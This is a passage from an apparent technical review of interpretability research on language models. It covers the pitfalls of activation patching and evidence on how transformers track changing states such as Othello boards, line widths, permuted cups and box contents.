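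Interventions can also produce activations that never occur naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a circle of radius $r$. Combining one point's horizontal coordinate with another's vertical coordinate can give a point outside the circle, at distance $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. They found that interventions using difference-of-averages vectors, sparse autoencoders and learned directions also produced unnatural activations, and they note that some experiments multiply features by up to 15. The change is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers. But it may activate a pathway that is not used in ordinary runs and happens to produce the expected answer.

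Researchers can add random vectors of the same length to the activations to test whether any change of that size would have the same effect. This test can't show that the chosen direction matters at ordinary strengths, so they should also try several strengths and compare the altered activations with natural ones. An effect that appears only at many times the natural strength is weak evidence about what the model normally does.

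A steering vector may simply promote a word. A vector added to the residual stream stays in the sum up to the last layer, so a vector for "accountant" may directly raise the score of "an" or "accountant" at that position. An attention head could also copy the vector to a later position without affecting the words in between. To test for direct promotion, Hanna and Ameisen altered the planning features while freezing all other features at their original values. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the planning features hurt about as often as it helped, so these features must have worked partly through others. For a goal several words away, researchers also need to test whether the words in between adapt to it, as later experiments on couplets do.

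An effect found with one wording may also shrink with another. When Munigety rephrased the sentences about names, the selective features still responded strongly, but removing one now lowered the logit difference by 0.42 on average instead of 0.89. Similarly, a component's effect may depend on what the rest of the model is doing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, test this by changing two components separately and together. If $Y(u,v)$ is the logit difference when the first component has output $u$ and the second has output $v$, with 0 for the ordinary output, they compute

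$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,0) - Y(0,v) + Y(0,0)$$

$T$ is zero if the second component's effect is the same whether or not the first has changed. For pairs of heads that GPT-2 small uses in the name task, $T$ was typically about 2.6% of the second head's effect, although the largest deviation within a run was typically 17%. The effects were therefore roughly additive in this task, but patching one component at a time wouldn't have shown this.

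### Can patching part of an activation mislead?

An obvious response to the problem of replacing too much is to replace only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If $w$ is a vector of length 1, this *subspace patching* changes activation $h_B$ to

$$h_B + (w\cdot h_A - w\cdot h_B)\,w$$

where $h_A$ comes from the source run. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that the patch can create the effect it appears to discover. Their smallest example is a network that turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is just $x$. The output ignores the first value. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. Only the third carries the signal.

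Patching from $x=5$ into $x=1$ along $w = (1/\sqrt2,\ 1/\sqrt2,\ 0)$, which mixes the ignored value with the dormant one, changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\times2+1=5$, exactly what the model outputs for $x=5$, although $w$ leaves out the only value that carries the signal in ordinary runs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to control which of two names the model would predict. Patching it removed 46.7% of the logit difference between the names. After they discarded the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the patch removed only 13.5%. Replacing all the layer's hidden values slightly strengthened the original answer. A direction in the residual stream passed the same kind of check, removing 140.7%, 127.5% and 123.6% of the difference in the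 same three tests. A figure above 100% means that the other name had the higher logit on average after the patch.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about the network. They argue that in the three-value network even the direction of the third value, which carries the signal, fails the check, because the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5 once they discard the part that the output ignores. This result depends on leaving the remaining vector shorter than length 1. If the vector is rescaled to length 1, the output is 5, but the supposedly illusory direction also passes, so the check can't separate the two directions in this network with or without rescaling. They also note that the feed-forward direction in GPT-2 changed only 4.2% of the model's choices,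 which they count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that half the logit difference is a lot for one component when several contribute to the answer.

A patch that works by activating a dormant pathway is poor evidence that the model ordinarily uses the information in the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend intervening on the residual stream, since everything the model computes at a position passes through it. They also recommend confirming the result by other means, such as finding the components that write to and read from the patched direction.

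### What a null result leaves open

When an intervention leaves a model's output unchanged, the relevant information may have been both at the site of the intervention and elsewhere, although *PatchLens* gives the usual interpretation that it was elsewhere instead. In Munigety's experiment, removing one name-selective feature lowered the logit difference by about 0.7 on sentences where that name was the answer, yet removing fifteen such features at once left the model correct on 98% of the test sentences.

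Later layers may also compensate for an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that removing one attention layer can cause another to take over part of its function. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such *self-repair* after removing single attention heads in models of various families and sizes. The repair is usually incomplete, but it varies greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeds the original effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite compensation of about 70%, which would leave a smaller but still visible effect. A continuous measure such as the logit difference is more likely to detect the remaining effect than a count of changed answers.

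Information may be spread across several components, so that patching any one of them has little effect. When Ma and Rui patched single heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B, no head had a measurable effect, and neither did the top three together. Patching the top five together redirected 46% of completions. Information can also be spread across positions, so researchers sometimes intervene on several at once. Wu, Geiger and colleagues looked for the order of the names in GPT-2 by training one direction across 16 positions before the last. Intervening on that direction produced the intended answer only 3% of the time, which supports their view that this information first forms at the last position.

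If researchers replace the activations at only one layer of a position with those from another prompt, later layers can still retrieve the original information from earlier words. Replacing the activations at every layer of that position prevents this. But the more activations researchers replace, the less they learn about where the information was, and replacing all of them at every position amounts to running the other prompt.

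## Do models represent the current state of a changing situation?

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) ran an early test in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, using two kinds of text that describe changing situations. In Alchemy, a passage lists the contents of several beakers of coloured liquid and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld consists of transcripts of computer-generated text games, in which a player might open a chest and take out a key. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, BART and T5, to continue these texts, and then used linear probes to recover facts about the final state, such as that the first beaker has two units of green liquid.

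The table gives the share of objects for which each method got every fact right:

| Method | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on BART | 75.0% | 95.2% |
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 96.9% |
| Probe on a network with random weights | 64.9% | 74.5% |
| Assume that nothing changed | 62.7% | 74.1% |
| Always choose the most frequent final state | 32.4% | 81.8% |

Probes clearly do better on the trained models than on models with random weights, though in Alchemy the gain is only about ten points. Recovering the whole state is much harder. The T5 probe got every fact in a passage right 14.3% of the time in Alchemy and 53.8% in TextWorld.

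The Alchemy probe read the final contents of a beaker from the words that first described it, which come before any of the instructions. This was possible because BART and T5 have an *encoder*, which processes the whole input at once and lets early positions draw on later text. It would be impossible in a model whose attention heads can read only earlier positions. The probe therefore found the outcome of a finished passage, which is different from a record that changes as the passage goes on.

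The probes also averaged activations over several tokens, covering the beaker's whole opening description in Alchemy and every mention of an object in TextWorld. Separate probes for single tokens in Alchemy worked best on the colour words of the beaker in question, and barely beat the 32.4% baseline on the descriptions of other beakers. In TextWorld, reading an object's state from mentions of a different object lowered the score by only one to three points, so the information was much less tied to the object's own mentions.

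To test whether the models use this information, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote pairs of Alchemy passages that began identically. One ended by emptying the first beaker and the other by emptying the second. They ran each model on the first passage but replaced the activations at the second beaker's description with those from the second passage. If the model treats both beakers as empty, it shouldn't write an instruction to pour from either. T5's continuations met this condition 75.4% of the time, compared with 37.9% and 29.1% in the two ordinary runs. BART's rate rose to 57.7%, from 20.4% and 16.1%. So the models use state information at those tokens, although swapping whole activations doesn't show that they use it in the form the probe reads.

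### A board that the model never sees

Board games allow a stricter test, because the moves determine the state exactly. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on only the move lists of 20 million games of random legal moves. Each playable square was a token.

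The model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games don't explain this. Li, Hopkins and colleagues picked one of the four possible first moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate on the full test set was still 0.02%.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the activation at the latest move. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% or more on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, while their error rate on the random network stayed above 25%. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

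Linear probes had difficulty reading the board because they were trained to label discs as black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model represents discs by whether they belong to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These labels swap after every turn, so a black disc is "mine" when Black is to move and "yours" when White is. To recover a disc's colour, a probe must combine its label with whose turn it is, which requires a hidden layer.

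With the new labels, linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, compared with at most 75.0% for linear probes that used black and white. Guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game gave 61.8%. The model's board state had been linearly decodable from the start, but researchers had to guess the right categories to find it.

Later work suggests that other networks do this too. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the "mine" and "yours" probe succeeds even on an Othello model with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board.

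### Changing the board and checking the moves

A model could represent the board without using it to choose moves. Suppose Black is to move, C4 is empty, D4 is white and E4 is black. Black may play C4 because that traps D4. If researchers alter the activation so that it represents D4 as black, a model that uses this representation should no longer predict C4 as a legal move, unless C4 traps discs in another direction.

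Li, Hopkins and colleagues made such edits by adjusting the activation until their nonlinear probe reported the desired board $B'$. Each step was

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(h), B')}{\partial h}$$

where $p(h)$ is the probe's output, $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy between that output and $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. They edited only the last position, starting at a middle layer and repeating the edit at every layer after it, because later layers otherwise restored some of the original information.

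For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, they took the model's $N$ most probable moves and counted as errors any illegal moves included and any legal moves left out. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result is especially strong evidence, since the model can't have learned the right moves for these boards from examples that appeared in training.

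Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a vector from their linear probe at each layer. To turn an opponent's disc into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square, which reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. To erase a disc, they added the "empty" direction, which reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. These results show that the direction that decodes the state also controls the output, which the Alchemy experiments couldn't establish because they swapped whole activations. Random damage to the model would be unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves of another board.

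### One board or many local rules?

A model that represents the board may not have learned the rules of Othello in a general form. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron from earlier work that roughly follows a narrow rule. If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule ignores who owned those discs, so it is sometimes wrong, for example when the opponent played A4 to trap discs in a different direction. Other parts of the model then have to correct the error.

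Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron, with the board and the latest move as inputs. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a specific pattern that makes a particular square legal.

Singh and colleagues tested whether the neurons do what their trees describe by choosing two patterns that each make the same square legal, then switching off the neurons matched to the first. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the model's probability for the square fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of positions with the first pattern, compared with 7.9% of positions with only the second. This suggests that the neurons contribute to the predictions they seem to be about, but in most positions other mechanisms kept the move fairly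 probable.

These findings are compatible with the model representing the board, because local rules can both compute the board and turn it into legal moves. But they are evidence that the model doesn't always work through a complete board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer that had all 64 squares right with the first that had all the legal moves right. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes got the moves right in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. It may use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Editing the model's representation of the board late in the game still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the model seems to use that representation alongside any shortcuts.

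The training data also matter. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) discusses work by Vafa and others on a version trained on real championship games. That model could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the experimenters replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random games didn't have these problems. Random play probably does more to make a model represent every legal move, because strong players' habits give it other ways to predict the next move.

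*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether Othello models use the board state when they learn new tasks. The experimenters fine-tuned the models on small datasets with randomly generated outputs, then examined their predictions on new sequences. A model that relied on the board would tend to give the same answer for different sequences that lead to the same position. The models showed little of this tendency, even though they nearly always made legal moves in the original game. A representation can therefore control one kind of prediction without being a general-purpose model of the game.

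Cao and colleagues probed for the rules rather than the board. Their linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those onto an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. The paper leaves causal tests to future work, so this shows only that the information is decodable.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku keeps its place in a line

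Othello-GPT only predicts Othello moves, but Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied state tracking in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a task it learned from ordinary text. The model had to decide where to break lines in a document of fixed width. Tokens don't come with character counts, so the model has to work out how many characters the current line contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. In the main example, the lines are 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", takes up ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

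Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability. A linear regression on the activation after layer 1 predicted the current character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985. They also trained a classifier with one label for each count from 1 to 150, and its typical error was about five characters.

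They then averaged the activations for each count. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance between them. If the averages lay on a straight line, the model would need very long vectors to keep 150 counts distinct. A curve avoids this and makes it easier to compare the current count with the line width. Certain attention heads rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads then attend strongly to an earlier line break when the current line is nearly full.

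Removing the subspace that contains the curve had a large effect on the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. For a finer test, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count in the "aluminum" example with

$$h \leftarrow h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for count $c$. They did this at three early layers and the last two tokens, giving the earlier token a count six lower so that the two stayed consistent. The substitution changed whether the model broke the line, and changing only the six dimensions was enough. This links the count to the decision, though the intervention covers one example.

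The model seems to work out the character count again at each token. Heads in the first layer attend to the last line break and to recent tokens. Together they estimate the count from the number of tokens since the break, at about four characters per token, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.

Gurnee and colleagues used this account to predict an error. In files that record changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a place from which to start counting, and some of the heads that attend to the previous line break also attend to "@@". Inserting "@@" into the example disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. The error is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the task gives no reason for "@@" to matter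 more than other pairs.

The researchers did not reach this account with probes alone. They first trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width, and didn't expect the line width to be represented only at line breaks. They made progress after using sparse features to identify which quantities to look for. As with probes for black and white discs in Othello, probing for the wrong variable gave a misleading picture. It is unclear how widely the result applies to other models. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* extended the experiment to open models and found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

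### Models fine-tuned to write plans

To solve a planning puzzle, a model has to account for what its earlier actions changed. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on two such puzzles. In Blocksworld, an arm moves blocks one at a time to build a target stack. In Logistics, aircraft carry packages between cities. Given a goal and a starting state, the model writes a list of actions. In the main version, its training examples didn't describe the intermediate states. On new problems of familiar size, 97% to 100% of its plans were valid.

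Emami and colleagues cut each valid plan at a random step and added every possible next action, valid or invalid. They averaged the activations over the tokens of that action and trained linear probes on the averages. Since over 90% of the actions were invalid, they scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of valid actions found with the share of "valid" predictions that are correct. A probe that labels every action invalid scores 0. The validity probes reached about 1.0 from the middle layers onwards.

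Probes for the state after the action gave mixed results. In Blocksworld, they predicted perfectly whether the arm was empty but did poorly on which block was on which. Emami and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how evenly the labels were balanced. A simpler explanation for the perfect score is that the name of the latest action gives the answer, since picking up or unstacking a block leaves the arm full, and putting down or stacking one leaves it empty. The positions of the other blocks depend on the starting state and earlier actions, so predicting them is a better test of state tracking.

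Averaging activations over an action's tokens makes the results harder to interpret, because the average can combine the verb from one token with the block names from others. A high score therefore shows that the tokens jointly contain the information the probe needs, but not that the model has brought it together at one position.

The models' outputs did not always reflect what the probes found. The validity probes were nearly perfect for models trained on the most efficient plans, yet these models ranked every valid next action above every invalid one in only 9% of the Blocksworld tests and 4% of the Logistics tests. Models trained on random valid actions did so about 80% of the time. But these models reached none of the goals on Blocksworld problems with six to ten blocks, more than any training problem had, even though the validity probes still worked well. Emami and colleagues didn't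 intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether the models use the information the probes detected when they plan.

### Updated at each step, or worked out again?

Strictly speaking, maintaining a state means updating it step by step, and a transformer's number of layers limits how many updates it can make in a row. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the Othello board move by move would take one layer per move, up to 60, and Othello-GPT has eight. It must therefore compute much of the board in parallel from the list of moves. For instance, a square is empty if its token hasn't yet appeared, and a probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy right after the first layer's attention.

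Some evidence suggests that the model also represents changes. Nanda and colleagues could decode which discs the latest move had flipped. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one of those discs moved the predictions towards those for a board where it hadn't flipped, reducing the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. This shows that the model uses information about the latest change, but not that it applies the change to a complete board from the previous move.

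Othello-GPT and Claude 3.5 Haiku maintain a state in the weaker sense that they compute an up-to-date record at each position, and interventions show that they use it. The evidence suggests that Haiku recalculates this record from the text at each token. BART and T5 also use state information, but their encoders see the whole passage before the decoder writes anything, so the experiment can't show a record changing over time. The planning models provide the weakest evidence, since the latest action alone may explain some of their probe results. Models can also make accurate predictions from an incomplete record. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) found this in transformers that tracked which group of states the current state belonged to but couldn't tell the states within that group apart.

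## How does state information reach later token positions?

An activation can depend on an event described hundreds of tokens earlier. A model can update a state step by step (incremental tracking) or look back once a question arrives (non-incremental tracking). It might also combine events in pairs, then combine the pairs into groups of four, and so on, in a tree structure.

### Three cups and four swaps

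Cups A, B and C stand in a row. Someone swaps the left two, then the right two, then repeats both swaps. The row goes from ABC to BAC, BCA, CBA and CAB. In this example, each swap occupies one token position, and the text ends with a question about which cup is on the left. The table shows what each method would store.

| Position | Step by step | Tree | Looking back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap 1 | BAC | BAC | "Swap the left two" |
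| Swap 2 | BCA | Layer 1: swaps 1–2 together, giving BCA | "Swap the right two" |
| Swap 3 | CBA | Layer 1: swaps 2–3 together. Layer 2: swaps 1–3, giving CBA | "Swap the left two" |
| Swap 4 | CAB | Layer 1: swaps 3–4 together. Layer 2: swaps 1–4, giving CAB | "Swap the right two" |
| Question | C, from the row at swap 4 | C, from the row at swap 4 | C, worked out from the four swaps |

If the model updates the row one swap at a time, the position of swap 4 needs CBA from the position of swap 3, which first needs BCA from the position of swap 2. Each transfer takes one layer because an attention head reads only the output of the layer below. Swap 1 acts on a known row and needs no transfer, so four swaps take three layers and 100 swaps take 99.

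A tree is faster because two swaps can be combined without knowing where the cups are. In layer 1, the token position of swap 4 reads swap 3 and stores their joint effect, which is to move the left cup to the right end. In layer 2, it reads the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2 and combines it with that of swaps 3 and 4. The number of swaps covered doubles with each layer, so 100 swaps take seven layers.

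A model that looks back can start from the left place and trace its cup backwards. Swap 4 didn't touch that place, and swap 3 moved the cup there from the middle. Swap 2 had moved it to the middle from the right, which swap 1 didn't touch, so the cup is C. The model never needs to work out the whole row, but the trace has one step per swap, so waiting for the question doesn't by itself reduce the number of layers needed.

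### How trained models track permutations

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained small language models on a general version of the cups problem to find out which method transformers learn. Each input was a sequence of 100 permutations (rearrangements) of either three or five objects, depending on the version of the task, and the model had to output the arrangement after each one. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, whose 12 layers are too few to perform 99 updates one after another.

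The patching tests changed the first permutation of a sequence, which changed the correct final answer. They then restored the original activations at one layer, for every position up to some point, and checked whether the original answer came back. In the cups example, a tree has carried the effect of swap 1 to the position of swap 2 after one layer, so both positions have to be restored at that stage. The stretch to restore grows exponentially with the number of layers in a tree, whereas it would grow by one position per layer with step-by-step updating.

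In the trained models it grew roughly exponentially, and so did the accuracy of linear probes for the arrangement. Some models used a variant that first computes whether the permutations so far amount to an odd or even number of swaps. A few early layers can compute this for every position at once, because the order of the permutations doesn't affect the result. After the four cup swaps, this step would narrow the row down to ABC, BCA or CAB, and a tree-like computation would then determine which. Probes could read odd or even from the early layers of these models, but in models with the plain tree they could read it only at the last layer or not at all.

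Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which of the two methods a model learned. Li, Guo and Andreas found no evidence that any of the models updated the state step by step. They caution that a matching pattern is necessary for a method but doesn't prove that the model uses it. The training also required an answer at every position, which ordinary text rarely does, and this requirement rewards computing the state early.

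### The limit set by depth

There are theoretical limits on what any of these methods can do in one forward pass. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), nearly all known results place the problems that transformers can solve without written reasoning in a class called TC⁰. *M²RNN* (2026) defines TC⁰ as the problems solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, built from gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Tracking permutations of five objects is among the hardest problems in another class, NC¹, whose circuits can get deeper as the input gets longer.

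If the two classes differ, as the standard conjecture holds, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives the shell game as an example of such a hard case. A fixed number of layers is enough to track three cups through any number of swaps, although the models that Li, Guo and Andreas trained didn't learn to do it that way. The limit on five cups also doesn't rule out success at moderate lengths. Those models were accurate up to about the length they had trained on, and then their accuracy fell steeply.

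Many everyday updates are easier to track than swaps. "Put the watch into Box 1" has the same effect on the watch whatever happened before, while the effect of "swap the contents of Boxes 1 and 2" depends on what the boxes held. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) therefore places problems whose updates only write values in an easier class than those in which the tracked variables interact.

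Written reasoning relaxes the limit because the model's output goes back into its first layer. If the model writes "BAC" after the first swap, it can start the second with all its layers still available. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) describes this as sending signals from deep layers to shallow ones. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that, under standard conjectures, a number of written steps proportional to the input length is enough for the five-object problem. Models can still be unreliable in practice. When the same paper tested ten models on five documents that each described 1,000 room swaps, three models solved all five by reasoning, and five solved at most one.

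### Tracking a coset instead of the full state

Zhang and Li describe the groups of states that their transformers could track as *cosets*. A *subgroup* $H$ is a set of rearrangements that includes leaving everything in place, and combining or undoing its members never leads outside it. The coset of a rearrangement $q$ is

$$Hq = \{hq : h \in H\}$$

where $hq$ means doing $h$ and then $q$. For the cups, let $H$ contain leaving the row alone, moving the left cup to the right end, and moving the right cup to the left end. One coset then consists of ABC, BCA and CAB, and the other of BAC, CBA and ACB. Any swap takes every row in one coset to a row in the other, so a model can keep the coset up to date without knowing which of its three rows is the right one.

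Zhang and Li trained four-layer transformers on sequences of 100 random rearrangements. Any kind of rearrangement was allowed, so position alone didn't reveal the coset. With three objects, the models identified the coset 99.9% of the time between positions 17 and 100, but the exact arrangement only 33.3% of the time. With four objects, each coset had 12 members, and a model that had the right coset picked the right member 8.3% of the time, or one time in 12. The 33.3% accuracy with three objects therefore reflects a nearly perfect record of the coset rather than an unreliable record of the full state.

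Shuffling the earlier inputs hardly changed the models' predictions at these later positions. This fits with models that tally their inputs, which attention can do in parallel, and it is no evidence that the models pass a state from one position to the next.

### Does one readout work at every position?

Zhang and Li also used a task in which order matters. The input $a$ adds one to a count $X$, and $a^{-1}$ subtracts one. The input $b$ adds the current value of $X$ to a total $Z$, and $b^{-1}$ subtracts it. The sequences $aab$, $aba$ and $baa$ therefore give totals of 2, 1 and 0. To update $Z$ at a $b$, a model needs the current value of $X$.

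Probes on the first layer of one model predicted the number of $a$ inputs so far, the number of $a^{-1}$ inputs, and the difference between them at positions 32, 64 and 100. On new sequences where the current input was $b$, the rounded prediction of the difference was always right. Predictions of the separate numbers were always right at positions 32 and 64, and right more than 99% of the time at position 100. At position 64, a probe on the current token's embedding got the number of $a$ inputs right only about 10% of the time.

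Zhang and Li fitted a separate probe at each of the three positions, so they warn that these results don't show that a single probe would work at all of them. The model could store the count along one direction at position 32 and another at position 64, and the separate probes would still recover it. This matters because a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a later layer can use the count most easily if it is stored along the same direction at each one.

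They therefore fitted a single probe to nine positions together, using second-layer activations scaled to the same length. On new sequences, it predicted the net count with an $R^2$ of at least 0.993 at every tested position from 16 to 100, in all three models. A shared probe for the count divided by the position also worked well, so it remains unclear which quantity the model stores. In a separate intervention, they added a direction associated with the count to first-layer activations at position 64. The predicted total rose if the input there was $b$ and fell if it was $b^{-1}$, as expected if the model uses the count to update the total.

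### Looking back in larger models

Most evidence for looking back comes from larger models that read short stories. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses stories about what characters know. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what Carla believes the cup contains.

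In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, activations mark each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind in the story. The model copies the marks for Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", where they serve as an *address*. When the question names Carla and the cup, the model also copies these marks to the final position, where they serve as a *pointer*. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the *payload* stored with the address. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. The model does this twice. The *binding lookback* retrieves only the mark "second drink", and the *answer lookback* uses that mark to retrieve the word "coffee".

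Prakash and colleagues tested this with a second story that reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the activation at the final colon from this story into the run on the original one. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activation already contained the word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is the right answer to neither story. The copied activation pointed to the first drink, which was beer in the original story. Disrupting the model's computation might sometimes produce "beer" too, since it is the only other drink in that story, but probably not as consistently as they observed.

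Other stories include a sentence stating whether one character can see what the other does. Between layers 24 and 31, patching only that sentence or only the question and answer tokens had little effect, but patching both together changed the answer. Prakash and colleagues explain that patching only one leaves the pointer and the address mismatched.

Each container in these stories gets its contents once, so the model has nothing to update. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, added a swap. Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, the text swaps their contents, and the model must say what is in Box R. In Gemma2-9B, information about the sock reached the answer directly from the sentence that first mentioned it. Patching the colon before the answer had a stronger effect than patching the full stop after the swap. The model seems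 to keep the original pairs and apply the swap when it retrieves the answer, by redirecting attention from Box R's original contents to those of Box S. Oh and Demberg found similar circuits in three other models, though the details differed between the Gemma and Llama families. Their main task has only one swap, so it gives little evidence of how these models would combine many.

Tang and colleagues tested longer series of changes, using the box stories described earlier. They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B at the last token before the answer. A probe for whether an object from the story was in the box in question was right almost 90% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A probe for which box each object was in was right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Probes on the sentences describing the operations also failed to recover the updated contents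 of the boxes those sentences changed. If the model applied the operations one after another, a box's earlier contents should become readable in earlier layers than its final contents, but they did not.

The model therefore seems to gather the relevant operations in parallel at the end, rather than track state incrementally. This can work because every operation names the object it affects, so the latest operation on an object determines its location. Tang and colleagues suspect that these explicit names are the main reason their results differ from those on permutations.

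The method can be crude when an object is removed from a box. Probes could detect the removal both at the object's name and, more accurately, at the box number. But erasing this information changed the model's answer only at the object's name. The signal that the model uses apparently doesn't record which box the object left. If so, when a hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove the hat from Box 0, the model should wrongly omit the hat when listing what is in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B made this mistake in 84% of such stories, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%.

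### What a probe can show before the question arrives

Suppose someone makes 64 swaps of the three cups, and a researcher probes the position of the last one before any question appears. Each method makes a different prediction:

| Method | Probe for the current row | What else a probe should find there |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Succeeds from layer 63 | The latest swap, in earlier layers |
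| Tree | Succeeds from layer 6 | The joint effect of the latest few swaps, in earlier layers |
| Looking back | Fails at every layer | The latest swap |
| Coset only | Right about a third of the time | Which coset the row is in |

A failed probe for the row is compatible with the model looking back at earlier tokens, but a linear probe can also miss a state that is present. The failure is stronger evidence for looking back if a similar probe succeeds on the same activations, as the probe for the box in question did in CodeLlama-13B. That success shows that the activations contain some information about the boxes that a linear probe can read.

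If a probe on the model's activations recovers the state much better than a probe on the raw text, that is evidence against the model only looking back at earlier tokens. Success at one layer doesn't show whether the model updates the state step by step or combines the updates in a tree. To tell these apart, researchers have to compare how quickly the state becomes readable across layers and positions. A successful probe also doesn't show that later positions use the state found at the probed position, because each position may compute its own state from the earlier inputs.

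Zhang and Li tested this last possibility in 40 trained transformers. They replaced the activation at position 51, after the third of four layers, with one from a sequence in a different coset. If later positions used that activation, their predictions should have shifted to match the new coset. The median share that shifted was 0.9% at position 52 and 0.05% at position 71. They ran a similar test on six recurrent networks, which pass a state from each position to the next by design. In these networks, swapping only the directions that encode the coset made 90.0% to 99.9% of predictions over the next 50 positions follow the new coset. The transformer result is suggestive but not conclusive, because in some models the replacement often failed to change the prediction even at position 51, only one layer remained to carry it to later positions, and the model may spread the state over several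 positions.

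## Can upcoming text be predicted from a model's present activations?

After "Madison Square Garden is located in", a model writes "New" and then "York". *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the activation that produces "New" already contains "York". The study used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, on passages from its training text. It kept only positions where the model predicted the next token correctly, so the results describe fairly predictable text.

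They trained linear probes to read a single activation, with a separate probe for each layer and each distance up to four tokens ahead. They also transplanted the activation at "in" to the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and checked which words the model then predicted. Nothing in that prompt suggests New York, so if the model writes "New York City", the information must have come from the transplanted activation.

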